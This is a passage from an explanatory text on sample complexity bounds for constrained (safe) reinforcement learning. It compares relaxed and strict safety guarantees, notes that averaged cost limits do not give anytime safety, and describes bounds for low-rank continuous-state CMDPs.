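No algorithm can do much better in general. The relaxed figure matches the known minimum for learning without any safety constraint, so safety requires almost no extra data if small violations are tolerated. The strict figure matches a known minimum for learners that can sample any state and action at will. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same dependence on 1/(ε²ζ²) for strict safety when the aim is a high average reward per step.

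The bounds assume finitely many states and actions, and Liu and colleagues also take the reward and cost functions as known and supply ζ to the algorithm. Even the 5 billion episodes would not provide anytime safety, because the strict guarantee only requires the final policy's average cost to meet the limit. That policy picks one of the training policies at random for each episode, so it would pass if half of them had costs 2 units above the limit and half had costs 2 units below.

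For continuous states, *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) replaces the number of states with the dimension d of a hidden linear structure in the physics. Its bounds on the total lost reward and the total violation over K rounds both grow as K^(3/4)/ζ. The averages per round therefore fall as K^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. Whether this rate is the best possible remains open. Each round involves 2H + 1 trajectories, or 101 for H = 50, and the bounds don't count violations on the auxiliary trajectories that the algorithm uses to learn the structure.
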